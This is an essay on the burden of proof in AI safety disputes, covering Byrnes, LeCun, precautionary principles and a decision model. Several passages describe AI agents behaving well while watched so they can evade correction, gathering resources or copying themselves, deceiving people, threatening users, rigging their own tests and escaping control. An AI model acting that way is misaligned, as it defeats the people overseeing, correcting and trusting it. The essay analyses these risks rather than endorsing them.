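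LeCun also gives reasons to doubt the hazard itself. He says that intelligence does not immediately give something the ability or desire to take over, and that a very dumb but specialised thing can kill a smarter one, as a virus can kill a person. A commenter who collected these posts thought the virus was LeCun's best point, because it suggests that people might defeat a smarter AI with narrow weapons prepared beforehand. Byrnes thinks LeCun's point about desire overlooks instrumental convergence. They disagree about how likely the harm is, and LeCun could be right about that regardless of who has the burden of proof.

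### Fears that nobody can refute

Suppose a critic says that a larger system might do something terrible that nobody can foresee. The team cannot design an experiment to test this, because the critic has not said what to look for. If this objection were enough to stop the team, it would also stop every other team, including those that work on alignment. For example, Byrnes studies how human social instincts work in the hope of giving AI something similar, and a critic could raise the same objection to that research.

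The same complaint is common in debates about law. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several examples and argues against them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, researchers at Princeton, say that estimates of the probability of catastrophe from general AI are not meaningful because no past data exist to calibrate them. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to keep to existing rules until they understand how much more risk AI poses than other computer systems. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and said that the state's approach had to be based on empirical evidence.

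The complaint justifies asking critics to be specific. In the legal terms used earlier, it supports a duty to produce evidence, which a critic can meet by describing a mechanism. Byrnes's objections to the reward proposals are specific enough, since a proponent can check each one against the design and change the design if the objection is right. The complaint does not justify making critics demonstrate the harm first, because they can describe a harm clearly long before anyone can demonstrate it.

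The argument from past false alarms is weaker. People have predicted disasters from new technology that never happened, but these examples are chosen in hindsight. To find out how often serious warnings are wrong, someone would have to list them all, including the forgotten ones, and count how many were right. Casper and colleagues give examples, also chosen in hindsight, that point the other way. In the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, industries cast doubt on sound warnings and delayed regulation until long after it was needed.

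False alarms are even harder to count because a warning that people heed in time may also look like one afterwards. Even a reliable rate of false alarms would be weak evidence about whether one particular mechanism is dangerous. If nineteen out of twenty warnings about new technology were wrong, a developer would have a reason to start out sceptical, but she would still have to read each warning because it could be the one that was right.

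### George's hope that people will adapt

George told the interviewer Daniel Faggella in The Trajectory's *Keep Strong AI as a Tool, Not a Successor* (2024) that "we are building this for the service of humanity" and that he saw no reason to build AI in a way that makes people obsolete. He also suggested several times that AI will develop gradually enough for people to react to the problems it causes. If so, waiting for critics to show a concrete hazard is fairly safe, because the hazard will appear while people can still do something about it.

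George is trying to discover the learning algorithm of the human cortex, which both he and Byrnes suspect is the key to general intelligence. Byrnes wants researchers to solve the problem of motives first, as he does with LeCun's programme. But he isn't asking for a law, and he told George that he, too, was basically unenthusiastic about government regulation of large training runs at that time.

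Byrnes doubts that understanding the algorithm will make the right motives obvious, because he thinks the human brain's innate drives come mainly from the hypothalamus and brainstem. A complete theory of the cortex would then explain how a person learns about the world but not why she enjoys company or dislikes pain. If his account of the brain is right, this is a specific reason to think that progress on the learning algorithm will not solve the problem of motives. Byrnes also had to guess at George's position on motives, because he could not recall George ever discussing them.

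Byrnes then disputes the idea that people will adapt. He points out that pandemics, climate change and cancer have long been obvious and severe problems that people have not solved. He admits that he picked these examples to suit his case. They show that people do not always solve obvious problems, which George could accept without giving up the argument.

Byrnes's argument about timing is more troubling for George. Hardly anyone pays attention to a new algorithm while it performs worse than existing ones. Byrnes's example is George's own research, which probably leads on a benchmark or two but which few people follow. Once an algorithm overtakes its rivals, developers can quickly redirect the world's existing chips, software and engineers to improving it. The time to adapt therefore starts when the algorithm causes problems that everyone can see and ends when it can irreversibly escape human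 control. Byrnes guesses that this might be a couple of years, but could be zero.

He adds that the problems might not grow steadily worse. People planning a coup usually behave loyally until they expect to win, and a capable agent with bad motives could do the same.

Both points assume that the dangerous system will come from a new kind of algorithm that improves very fast. George shares the first half of that assumption, so it is fair to put the argument to him. It is weaker against someone who expects general AI to grow out of language models, which governments, journalists and outside researchers have watched for years.

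### Train, observe, correct, repeat

The fourth argument is that developers have a selfish reason to deal with hazards, because an agent that lies or fakes its results is a bad product whether or not critics complain. They would fix it with the usual agent debugging loop, which *The Era of Experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem* describes. The programmers train the agent and see what it does. If they don't like its behavior, they turn it off, change the reward function or the training environment, and try again.

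The loop works today because the agent's mistakes are usually easy to see and do little harm. When the boat spins in circles, its programmers can see it, and its software doesn't account for the possibility that they might change its score. The programmers lose some computing time and start again.

In 2025, Byrnes discussed the dishonesty of o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, with commenters on his post. He thought it came from a minor problem in the training setup that the big companies would soon correct without new ideas. Training can teach such a model that getting the right answer in mathematics is good, so the same kind of training can teach it that flagrant lying is bad.

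His objection concerns later agents that can plan around correction. An agent that can predict its programmers' reactions will prefer a plan that still works if they intervene, just as a person who thinks the cafeteria may be closed packs a lunch. The simplest such plan is to behave well while the programmers are watching. They then see nothing to correct and never get to the second step, and meanwhile the agent can gather resources or copy itself elsewhere.

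Warnings might come first, such as an agent trying to hide something and failing. Byrnes fears that programmers would treat this as one more bug, train the agent until the behaviour disappeared, and carry on. He cites the muted reactions when Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023 and when o3 deceived people. The training might remove the cause of the behaviour or only teach the agent to avoid being caught, and the programmers would see the same improvement either way.

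### Why others expect the loop to keep working

Some people think that each generation of AI can help developers check the next. A commenter in another online discussion compares this to mathematical induction. He says developers can use the fairly smart, well-aligned models they already have to monitor models that are only slightly smarter. He argues that the new model is less capable than its monitor for most of its training, so developers can instil good values early and preserve them from there. He considers the first step proven because, in his view, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus is already well aligned.

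Mathematical induction is reliable because every step is certain, but nobody claims that each generation of AI is certain to pass on good values to the next. If each generation independently had a 99 per cent chance of doing so, ten generations in a row would succeed about 90 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent each, that falls to about 60 per cent. Developers could improve these odds by repeating failed steps, provided that they could tell which steps had failed.

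A proposal on Anthropic's alignment research blog is meant to make that more likely. Developers would audit a model at several points during training, using many methods in parallel. They would study its internal workings as well as its answers, and question it outside its usual role as an assistant. If they found signs of misalignment, they would quickly look for an approximate cause, rewind the later stages of training as far as necessary, and try again with what they had learned. This is still the debugging loop, but behaving well in front of its programmers would not be enough for an agent to get past it.

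The proposal depends on how often training produces well-aligned models, because even an audit that catches most bad models gives much less assurance when good ones are rare. Suppose developers train 100 models, of which 50 are well aligned, and the audit passes every good model and catches nine out of ten bad ones. Then 55 models pass, and 5 of those are bad, or one in eleven. If only 10 of the 100 models are well aligned, 19 pass and 9 of those are bad, which is nearly half. Repeating the process until a model passes does not change this unless the developers learn how to produce more good models. It could make things worse if they instead learn how to produce models that pass audits.

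Liron Shapira, one of the people most worried about AI, was surprised that a recent version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had become so capable while remaining friendly and open to correction. He had interviewed Byrnes before and invited him back to discuss what this should change. In *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly*, Shapira describes Byrnes as concerned about the next generation of AI, which will not be as friendly as Claude seems to be. This is consistent with Byrnes's view that current agents are friendly because they imitate human text. But it also means that no amount of good behaviour from them would change his mind about the agents he fears, which a proponent may reasonably find frustrating.

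Byrnes also does not accept that companies will avoid running an AI with bad motives. He associates Steven Pinker and Melanie Mitchell with the hope that nobody would want to run one. He replies that slave owners made money from people who hated them and were waiting for a chance to revolt. A company that cares only about profit has little reason to look for a hidden motive in an agent that does excellent work.

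### What counts as showing a concrete hazard

A rule that critics must show a hazard can be easy or almost impossible to satisfy, depending on whether they can do so by explaining how the harm could occur, by demonstrating it in a small system, or only by pointing to a real incident.

A mechanism is enough if it tells other people what to look for. Scientists predicted damage to the ozone layer and the warming of the climate before anyone had detected either. Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway write in *Merchants of Doubt*, in a passage quoted by Casper and colleagues, that these predictions motivated people to check. An AI critic can also give people something to check by saying which part of the training would produce the bad behaviour, roughly how capable the agent must be, and what programmers would see in weaker agents if the critic were right. Byrnes does well at identifying the part of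 the training responsible. He is vaguer about how capable the agent must be, and for the worst failures he predicts that programmers may see nothing unusual.

Critics sometimes have a good reason to withhold details, because an accurate account of why a method would produce a dangerously capable agent might help somebody build one. Byrnes, for example, generally avoids arguing about whether language models could reach general intelligence because he worries about spreading hazardous information. A rule that always required critics to explain publicly how a danger would arise would penalise those who are most careful about spreading such information.

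A small demonstration is harder to dismiss. In one case, explored in Google DeepMind's work on MONA, a coding agent rigs its own tests, which shows that the training rewards cheating when cheating is possible. A sceptic can object that the researchers staged this by leaving the tests where the agent could edit them, or that the result is no evidence about a much larger system.

Researchers could address the first objection with an experiment in which an agent can always edit its tests, but in half of its 400 runs the instructions say that a person will read the log. Suppose the agent cheats in 4 of the 200 runs with the warning and in 60 of the 200 without it. Opportunity alone cannot explain the difference between 2 and 30 per cent, because it was the same in both groups. The agent behaves differently when it has reason to think someone will check. A sceptic could still say that the warning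 reminded the agent of the rules. To test that, the researchers would need a third group that received a reminder of the rules but was not told that anyone would read the log.

The second objection is harder to answer. The researchers could repeat the experiment with larger models and see whether the cheating increases. If it does, a trend across three or four model sizes is still weak evidence about a model a thousand times larger. If it decreases, the larger models may be more honest, or they may be better at recognising an experiment. A demonstration can therefore show that a hazard exists in a small system, but failing to demonstrate a hazard is poor evidence that a large system is safe.

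Critics must also apply the same standard to good and bad results. Byrnes says that the good behaviour of chatbots is no guide to how agents that learn mostly from reward will behave. If so, the bad behaviour of chatbots is no guide either, unless it comes from the part of training that they share with those agents. Byrnes does attribute it to that shared part, reinforcement learning. Researchers could test this by comparing versions of one model trained with different amounts of reinforcement learning, which would be more convincing than a collection of alarming transcripts.

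Real incidents can't be dismissed as staged, but people who agree about what happened may still disagree about why. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some saw this as a clear case of misaligned agents, but Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, calls it more a systems problem than an alignment problem. If he is right, the remedy is largely better engineering around the agents, and the incident is weaker evidence against the way OpenAI trained them.

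For most technologies, waiting for an incident would be tolerable because engineers can learn from the first crash. But in Byrnes's worst case, an agent takes control and keeps it, so nobody could apply the lesson. If only incidents count as evidence, the rule cannot protect anyone against that case. If critics may also use mechanisms and demonstrations, the rule is much more reasonable, and Byrnes has already met a good part of it.

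### When waiting for evidence prevents it

Another objection, from Casper and colleagues, is that governments that refuse to regulate AI until they have strong evidence of harm may never get that evidence, because companies hold most of it and have little reason to share it. After the Bing Chat episode, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the technical and organisational choices that led to them. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put known dangers in writing, because the documents could be used against them in court.

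The available evidence is also uneven. Researchers can easily test whether a language model makes openly prejudiced statements, but subtler bias in its associations is harder to find and can survive the training that removes open prejudice. A run of good results can also mislead people. The space shuttle *Challenger*'s nine successful launches helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings before the tenth.

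Their solution is to separate two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, and they accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone it. Process regulation limits how developers work, for example by requiring them to register large models, assess risks, report incidents or let outsiders examine a system. They think ignorance is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because such rules produce information and impose little burden. A badly chosen registration threshold, for example, would leave some companies with unnecessary paperwork.

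Much of this argument about governments also applies to research. A team with a new training method has the code, the logs and the failed runs, while an outside critic may have only a paper with two sentences on the reward function. If the critic must demonstrate a hazard, she will usually fail, even if the hazard is real and the team's own logs contain signs of it. Anyone who wants critics to carry the burden of proof should also want proponents to publish their methods and failures, or at least show them to someone independent, because otherwise the rule rewards teams for withholding information.

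The argument also works against Byrnes. Small experiments provide evidence about a new approach, and halting them until someone has a convincing safety argument would cut off that evidence. Under the distinction Casper and colleagues draw, such a halt is a substantive rule, the kind that ignorance may be a reason to postpone. Byrnes could reply that the experiments he wants to stop are mostly about making agents more capable and would reveal little about their motives, which researchers can study separately. That is plausible for George's work on the cortex but less so for a small agent with a new kind of reward function, because watching what the agent learns to pursue is one of the few ways to find out whether the reward function is good.

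The process rules that Casper and colleagues propose mostly apply to frontier systems, meaning the most advanced models, and some rules of this kind take effect only above a certain cost or amount of computing power. A team with a single graphics card would fall outside them, even if its idea later proved important. Paperwork that is minor for a large company could also take up a significant share of a three-person team's time. A duty on early research would therefore have to be light, perhaps a few pages on how the agent gets its reward, what went wrong in the small runs, and what the team would need to see before making the system much larger.

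Publishing even that much could help others copy a dangerous method. Casper and colleagues suggest giving the authorities developers' full documents and the public a redacted version. A research team could do the same with its logs, as could a critic with a mechanism they are afraid to publish.

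## How the cost of being wrong sets the burden

A few pages of explanation would take a research team little effort, but a halt until somebody solves the problem of motives could last for years. If the approach is safe, people would wait years for its benefits and gain nothing from the delay. If it is dangerous and the team scales it anyway, the loss could be far greater. Any rule about the burden of proof makes one of these mistakes less likely and the other more likely. Environmental regulators have argued about the same choice for decades, mostly in debates over the *precautionary principle*, a family of rules that allow or require protective action before anyone has proven a serious harm.

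### Rio and Wingspread

An often-quoted version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to put off cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. A government may still do nothing because the damage would be minor or the measure too expensive, and Principle 15 does not assign the burden of proof to anyone. Under a similar rule for AI, a company could not answer Byrnes simply by pointing out that nobody has proven the danger, but it could still answer that halting its research would cost too much.

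In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others met at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin and agreed on a stronger version of the precautionary principle. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), which convened the meeting, published the full statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The statement calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm" to health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. It does not require the harm to be serious or irreversible, or the measures to be cost-effective. It also states that the proponent of the activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof".

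Byrnes's demand of LeCun, Silver and Sutton closely resembles the Wingspread position, though he does not cite it. But the Wingspread participants left the standard of proof open, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, says everything depends on what those with the burden must show. The usual idea, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, is that proponents must show safety up to some threshold. Critics often assume that proponents would have to prove safety with absolute certainty, which would halt all progress, but the entry calls this a misconception. It also describes a shared burden, under which opponents bring some evidence of serious harm and proponents supply information about the activity. In AI research, that would be close to asking the critic to describe a mechanism for the harm and the research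 team to respond.

### Harm, evidence and remedy

The philosopher Neil Manson argued in 2002 that all the versions have the same three parts: a kind of damage, a level of evidence that an activity might cause it, and a remedy. Filling in the parts differently produces a new version. The table shows the parts for the two declarations, for a strict version that Sunstein takes from the lawyer Richard Stewart, and for one way of putting Byrnes's 2026 rule in these terms.

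| Version | Harm | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Do not postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread | Any threat to health or the environment | Cause and effect not fully established | Take precautions and put the burden on the proponent |
| Stewart's "prohibitory" version | Substantial harm | An uncertain potential for harm | Ban the activity unless its supporters show no appreciable risk |
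| Byrnes's rule | Powerful agents with ruthless motives | Reasoning from how the training method works | Do not build them this way without a much better plan for making them friendly |

LeCun could accept the Rio version and reject Byrnes's rule without contradicting himself. He might think that reasoning about machines no one has designed yet is too weak as evidence, or that the remedy is too drastic. So asking whether someone believes in "the" precautionary principle doesn't settle much.

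Sunstein suggests matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. The economist Alan Randall adds that a good remedy should protect people and produce new evidence about the threat. He would require less evidence before using a remedy that is more likely to produce new evidence.

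By that reasoning, asking a team for a safety argument needs less justification than a ban. When the team tries to write down why its agent should stay honest, it may discover that it has no answer, or it may think of an experiment that would provide one. A ban protects people if the approach is dangerous but doesn't help anyone find out whether it is. Byrnes's rule falls between the two, because he wants to stop work on the agents' abilities while encouraging work on their motives.

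### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein accepts weak versions of the precautionary principle, such as the Rio Declaration's. He considers them sensible, almost truisms, and useful against people who demand unambiguous proof of harm. He objects to rules that require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He assumes that these rules require the risk to have some scientific plausibility, but very little.

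He objects that such a rule gives no guidance, not that it is too cautious. Every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. If a government requires long tests before it allows a new drug, it protects patients from an unsafe drug but keeps a good one from patients who need it now. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. Strict limits on arsenic in drinking water may raise small water companies' costs so much that people dig private wells, which can contain even more arsenic. In each case, a regulator who follows the rule consistently must forbid both the activity and the precaution.

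He thinks people miss this because they look at only some of the risks. Losing what they have feels worse than missing out on a gain, and vivid dangers come to mind more easily than dull ones. It is easy to picture an AI takeover but hard to picture the patients who would have recovered if some treatment had arrived two years earlier.

Applied to a new AI training method, the strong rule would forbid scaling because the agent might escape human control. It would also forbid waiting, because the agent might have discovered medicines, and demanding a safety argument, because producing one takes time. A proponent of the method could therefore cite Wingspread to require Byrnes to prove that delay is harmless.

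Scaling a new approach and delaying it can both put lives at risk, but even rough estimates of the two risks can help someone decide between them. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a successful AI would save 100,000 lives a year, and that the approach has a one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, about eight billion people. Each year of delay then loses 100,000 lives, while the expected loss from the approach is 800,000. If a year spent on a safety argument halves the danger, it saves 400,000 lives in expectation and is well worth the delay. If it reduces the danger by only a tenth, it saves 80,000, which is fewer than the delay loses.

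Randall replies that Sunstein's argument works only if any risk at all triggers the rule and if the risks of action and inaction are typically about equal. Most versions of the rule refer to severe dangers, and historical studies of asbestos and similar cases suggest that these risks are often far from equal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this reply but keeps Sunstein's point that a precaution must not leave people facing a greater threat overall. Anyone who wants to delay an AI research direction therefore has to say what people will do in the meantime and whether that is safer.

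### Steel's proportionality

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel builds that lesson into the principle. He starts from a general rule that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats. To apply the rule to a particular case, one must specify the harm, the level of knowledge and the precaution, much as in Manson's scheme. Steel then requires the three to be in proportion, which he defines by two tests.

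*Consistency* means that a version of the precautionary principle may not recommend both for and against the same precaution. Suppose the version is "if a scientifically plausible mechanism leads from an activity to catastrophe, restrict the activity". A regulator has to apply the same rule to the restriction. If an equally plausible mechanism leads from the restriction to catastrophe, the version fails, and the regulator must demand better evidence or choose a different precaution, then repeat the test. *Efficiency* means choosing the least costly precaution among those that pass.

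Werndl (2016), in *Book review*, reports that for catastrophes Steel favours a version much like this one, which would either phase out the dangerous activity or significantly restrict it. Byrnes has proposed a way LeCun's design could cause harm, and the two disagree partly about whether it is scientifically plausible. If it is, Steel's version would support some restriction even though nobody has seen the harm.

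Byrnes would halt the rest of LeCun's programme until somebody solves the problem of motives, but Leventov thinks people will need AI to help them solve it. If Leventov is right, extending the halt to all capable AI could delay the solution while knowledge of how to build dangerous agents spread by other routes. A general halt could therefore plausibly lead to the catastrophe it is meant to prevent, which makes it hard to reconcile with the consistency test. A halt to one research direction is much easier to reconcile with the test, because the helpful AI could come from other research.

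A demand for a written safety argument before scaling is even easier to defend. It is hard to see how several more months of thought about one training method could cause a catastrophe, unless a more reckless developer is close behind. If the written argument and contained experiments would give enough protection, a halt would sacrifice more than necessary. Byrnes would answer that they would not be enough, which is a factual claim and could be right.

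Steel also answers critics of precaution who point to a history of false alarms. He reviewed the cases they cite as excessive and found that governments had often adopted no regulation at all. Where governments had acted, the measures were mostly limited and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on products containing the sweetener saccharin. Late responses to real hazards, by contrast, repeatedly led to serious and lasting harm. He explains the pattern by noting that delay is more likely when an influential party gains soon from an activity and the harm is uncertain or distant.

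AI companies fit that description well. But Steel's cases mostly concern substances and products already in use, where investigators could look for victims. His pattern is a reason to distrust a developer who calls for endless study of a deployed system. It is weaker evidence about an idea in a research paper, because nobody has a comparable record of research directions stopped or allowed at that stage.

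### Gardiner's conditions

Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, instead keeps a drastic rule but restricts it to special cases. His rule in *A core precautionary principle* (2006) is *maximin*, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin leads to silly choices if it is used everywhere. If one option yields 7 or 6 depending on luck and the other yields 15 or 5, maximin requires choosing the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

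Gardiner identifies the cases in which the rule makes sense by starting from three conditions that the political philosopher John Rawls suggested: nobody can reliably estimate the probabilities, the people deciding care relatively little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees, and the rejected options have unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner adds that the outcomes considered must be realistic. His everyday example is buying insurance. He says that people who disagree about climate policy are really disagreeing about whether the conditions hold, and the same seems true of AI.

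For a new research direction, the condition about gains is much harder to grant than the condition about probabilities, because a proponent who expects AI to cure diseases cares a lot about gains above the guaranteed minimum. Byrnes could say that a halt would only postpone those gains, but he also admits that the problem of motives may have no solution, in which case they would never come by this route.

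LeCun would attack the condition about realism, since he thinks discussing a machine without a design is speculation. He could hardly deny that a takeover would be unacceptable. But maximin supports waiting only if the worst outcome of waiting is better than the worst outcome of going ahead. If another laboratory might scale the same approach anyway, the two worst outcomes could be the same, and maximin would give no reason to wait.

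Whether Gardiner's conditions are met also depends on the stage of development. A weak agent in a closed simulation cannot realistically cause an unacceptable outcome, so his rule does not apply to it. The rule might apply to a large training run that could produce an agent able to plan around its programmers. This fits the view that the burden should grow with scale better than the view that it should apply as soon as an approach is proposed.

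Some philosophers doubt that Gardiner has found the core of precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a handful of practices from navigation match people's intuitions better than his single rule, and rejects ranking precautionary principles from weak to strong. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* points out that versions of the principle like his and Steel's can conflict with ordinary cost-benefit analysis. That may be a fault or the purpose of such rules, depending on whether one trusts the estimates behind the analysis.

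### A simple model

A small calculation can show which estimates matter most. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured any of its numbers. A judge is deciding whether to demand a safety argument before a team scales a new approach. The calculation uses these quantities:

- p is the chance that the approach is dangerous.
- L is the loss if a dangerous approach goes ahead.
- q is the chance that the demand averts this loss.
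- D is what the demand costs in work and delay.
- f is the chance that the demand wrongly blocks a safe approach.
- V is the value of a safe approach.

The approach is dangerous with probability p, and the demand then prevents the loss with probability q, so the demand saves p × q × L on average. It always costs D. The approach is safe with probability 1 − p, and in that case the demand destroys V with probability f. The judge should therefore make the demand when

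pqL > D + (1 − p)fV

which, solved for p, becomes

p > (D + fV) ÷ (qL + fV).

Suppose that L is 1,000, V is 10 and D is 1, and that the demand stops half of the dangerous approaches (q = 0.5) and a fifth of the safe ones (f = 0.2). The threshold is then 3 ÷ 502, or about 0.6 per cent. A judge who puts the chance of danger at one per cent should therefore demand the argument, even though the approach is very likely to be safe.

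If q is only 0.05, the demand prevents the harm just one time in twenty, so the threshold rises to 3 ÷ 52, or about 5.8 per cent, even though the harm is equally bad. The demand could fail this often because teams with dangerous approaches write persuasive arguments that contain an error, because judges approve the arguments without careful scrutiny, or because a rival developer scales the approach anyway.

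The formula compares making the demand with letting the team go ahead, but the judge might also stop the approach outright. Suppose stopping it is certain to prevent the loss but also gives up V. With the other numbers unchanged, the best choice then depends on p as follows.

| Chance that the demand averts the loss (q) | Let the team go ahead | Demand a safety argument | Stop the approach |
|---|---|---|---|
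| 0.9 | p below 0.3% | p from 0.3% to 6.5% | p above 6.5% |
| 0.5 | p below 0.6% | p from 0.6% to 1.4% | p above 1.4% |
| 0.05 | p below 1.0% | Never | p above 1.0% |

When q is 0.05, a safety argument is never the best choice. At the 5.8 per cent threshold it beats doing nothing, but the judge should already have stopped the approach at a much lower level of danger. Whether to ask proponents for an argument, rather than ban the approach or leave them alone, depends on whether the judge can use the argument to tell dangerous work from safe work.

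Suppose a demand for evidence of safety blocks 20 per cent of new approaches at random, whether they are safe or not. If the approaches are dangerous enough for random blocking to help, banning them all would help more. If they are not, random blocking does more harm than good. The demand is therefore worth making only if it blocks a larger share of the dangerous approaches than of the safe ones.

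LeCun says that there is nothing concrete to debate before somebody has a credible design. He can be read as saying that nobody could tell a good safety argument from a bad one at the idea stage, so the verdict on it would be a matter of chance. Byrnes thinks a competent reader can tell, because a proposed reward function either does or does not give a capable agent reasons to cheat. His exchanges with proponents provide some evidence for this, since he found specific faults in their designs and Leventov responded with specific changes. But he has yet to show that readers would also recognise a good plan. If they would reject good and bad plans alike, his rule amounts to a ban, and he would have to defend it as a ban.

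The stopping column makes bans look better than they are, because it assumes that they work. If q is low only because rivals would carry on, stopping one team would also achieve little. The column also assumes that a wrongly blocked approach is lost forever. If the team can come back with a better argument, the mistake only causes a delay, and V is much smaller.

### Bengio on high stakes

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, answers many of the reasons people have given him for not worrying about advanced AI. He argues that because the stakes are high and the basic case for danger is compelling, people should have "very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about". He finds that the reasons usually fall far short of this. He says many are intuitions of people who feel certain that there is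 no danger but cannot supply a chain of reasoning.

In the model, the standard of proof for dismissing a worry rises with the size of the possible loss, L, even if the judge has no special preference for caution. With the original numbers, the threshold is 0.6 per cent, so she may skip the demand only if she is at least 99.4 per cent confident that the approach is safe. If the loss is a hundred times larger, she must be about 99.994 per cent confident. If the loss is only as large as the possible gain, with L and V both equal to 10, 57 per cent is enough.

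But Bengio's claim is about dismissing concern, and a judge can't tell from it alone what to do about that concern. A judge who lacks strong evidence of safety has a reason to look for something that would reduce the danger. Whether a safety argument would reduce it depends on q, and greater harm does not by itself raise q.

His claim also holds only if the benefits of going ahead are small compared with the harm. If V were 1,000, as large as L, the threshold in the original example would rise from 0.6 to about 29 per cent. Bengio accepts that a rational decision has to weigh benefits against dangers. He considers an AI that quickly doubles human life expectancy but might also kill everyone or end freedom and democracy, and concludes that the bet is "not worth much". He would rather find the cure for cancer a bit later and use the time for research on controlling AI. This argument is convincing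 if the wait is short and the research makes progress. Someone who expects the wait to last for generations would put V higher, and could share Bengio's fears but still object to waiting.

### What the model leaves out

The judge in the model knows p, but the actual dispute is largely about what p is. If one expert says 0.1 per cent and another says 10 per cent, their average is about 5 per cent, well above most of the thresholds in the table. The more optimistic expert will not accept that a colleague's alarm should decide the matter, and the average looks more exact than what either expert knows. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson uses the term *tuxedo fallacy* for this sort of mistake, in which people treat a decision about the unknown like a bet in a casino, where the odds are fixed. The thresholds in the table can be misused in the same way. Their value is in showing which way a change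 in each estimate pushes the decision.

Some philosophers would give extra weight to the worst outcome when probabilities are in dispute. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes two reasons for doing so: a dislike of unknown probabilities, and the view that worse outcomes deserve more attention even when the probabilities are known. The paper favours the second. The difference would matter if researchers agreed that the chance of danger was 0.4 per cent, just under the 0.6 per cent threshold. Someone who was cautious only because nobody knew the odds could then let the team go ahead, but someone who gives more weight to worse outcomes might still demand a safety argument. Many people give worse outcomes this extra weight when money is at stake. Sunstein notes that most would rather lose $20 for certain than take a one per cent chance of losing $1,980, although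 the gamble costs slightly less on average.

The model also leaves out whether people can undo a mistake. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that a reversible option has extra value when the decision-maker expects to learn more later. A government that leaves a forest standing can still turn it into farmland next year, but it cannot quickly restore a forest it has cleared. Similarly, an AI approach can usually still be scaled after a year's wait, but nobody can take back a dangerous method once it is public. This supports Byrnes's worry about publishing the capable part of a design first. But delay also does irreversible harm, since a patient who dies during the wait cannot benefit from a later cure.

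People can also learn about p before they commit. With the original numbers and p at 1 per cent, demanding an argument is the best choice. But suppose a cheap small run gives a warning sign in 80 per cent of dangerous approaches and 10 per cent of safe ones. After a warning, the chance of danger rises to about 7.5 per cent, and the judge should stop the approach. Without a warning, it falls to about 0.2 per cent, and the team can go ahead without further argument. The judge no longer needs to demand an argument in either case, which is roughly what people who trust gradual development hope for.

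If a dangerous approach is no more likely than a safe one to give a warning in a small run, the chance of danger stays at 1 per cent after the run. Byrnes expects something like this for the worst failures, in which case the judge would again have to demand an argument.

Very small probabilities cause a different problem. Suppose a critic puts the chance of danger at one in a billion but sets L at ten trillion in the units of the model. With q still at 0.5, the formula favours the demand by a wide margin. If the formula went against the critic, the critic could reverse the result by imagining a larger disaster. The philosopher Martin Peterson has discussed a rule that excludes every option with any chance of an outcome worse than some limit. Without a minimum probability, that rule could exclude every option in AI research, including waiting.

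Most defenders of precaution avoid this by requiring the threat to be realistic or scientifically plausible. The philosopher David Resnik requires scientific arguments for the threat, such as an analogy with known cases or a good fit with accepted theory. On his account, a threat can be plausible even if it almost certainly won't happen. A critic can pass his test by describing how training would produce a bad motive, but not by merely saying that something terrible might happen. Byrnes has less need than most to argue from tiny probabilities, because he thinks ruthless motives are the default for agents built this way.

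A safety argument would help little against an unspecified disaster. The team would have nothing specific to address, so q would be close to zero no matter how large the critic made L.

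## How other sciences settled the burden before research went ahead

In June 1971, Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg because he feared that one of Berg's experiments could be disastrous. Berg's team planned to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and his student Janet Mertz wondered whether the virus's DNA would also reproduce inside bacteria. According to Donald Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), Pollack objected that the bacterium they had in mind lives in the human gut, and that SV40 makes human cells in a dish look like tumour cells.

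Nobody had shown that such a bacterium could give anyone cancer, but nobody could rule it out. Physicists later faced a similar choice about particle colliders, and biologists now face one about mirror life. In all three cases, people argued about whether to do the research at all, not whether to sell a product.

### Recombinant DNA

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In July 1974, Berg and several colleagues published a letter asking scientists to voluntarily hold off on two kinds of experiment with it. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one kind would give bacteria a type of resistance that their species lacked. The other would join genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that can move between bacteria. The signatories had no evidence of harm, and some of them were leaders in this research who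 would have to stop their own work.

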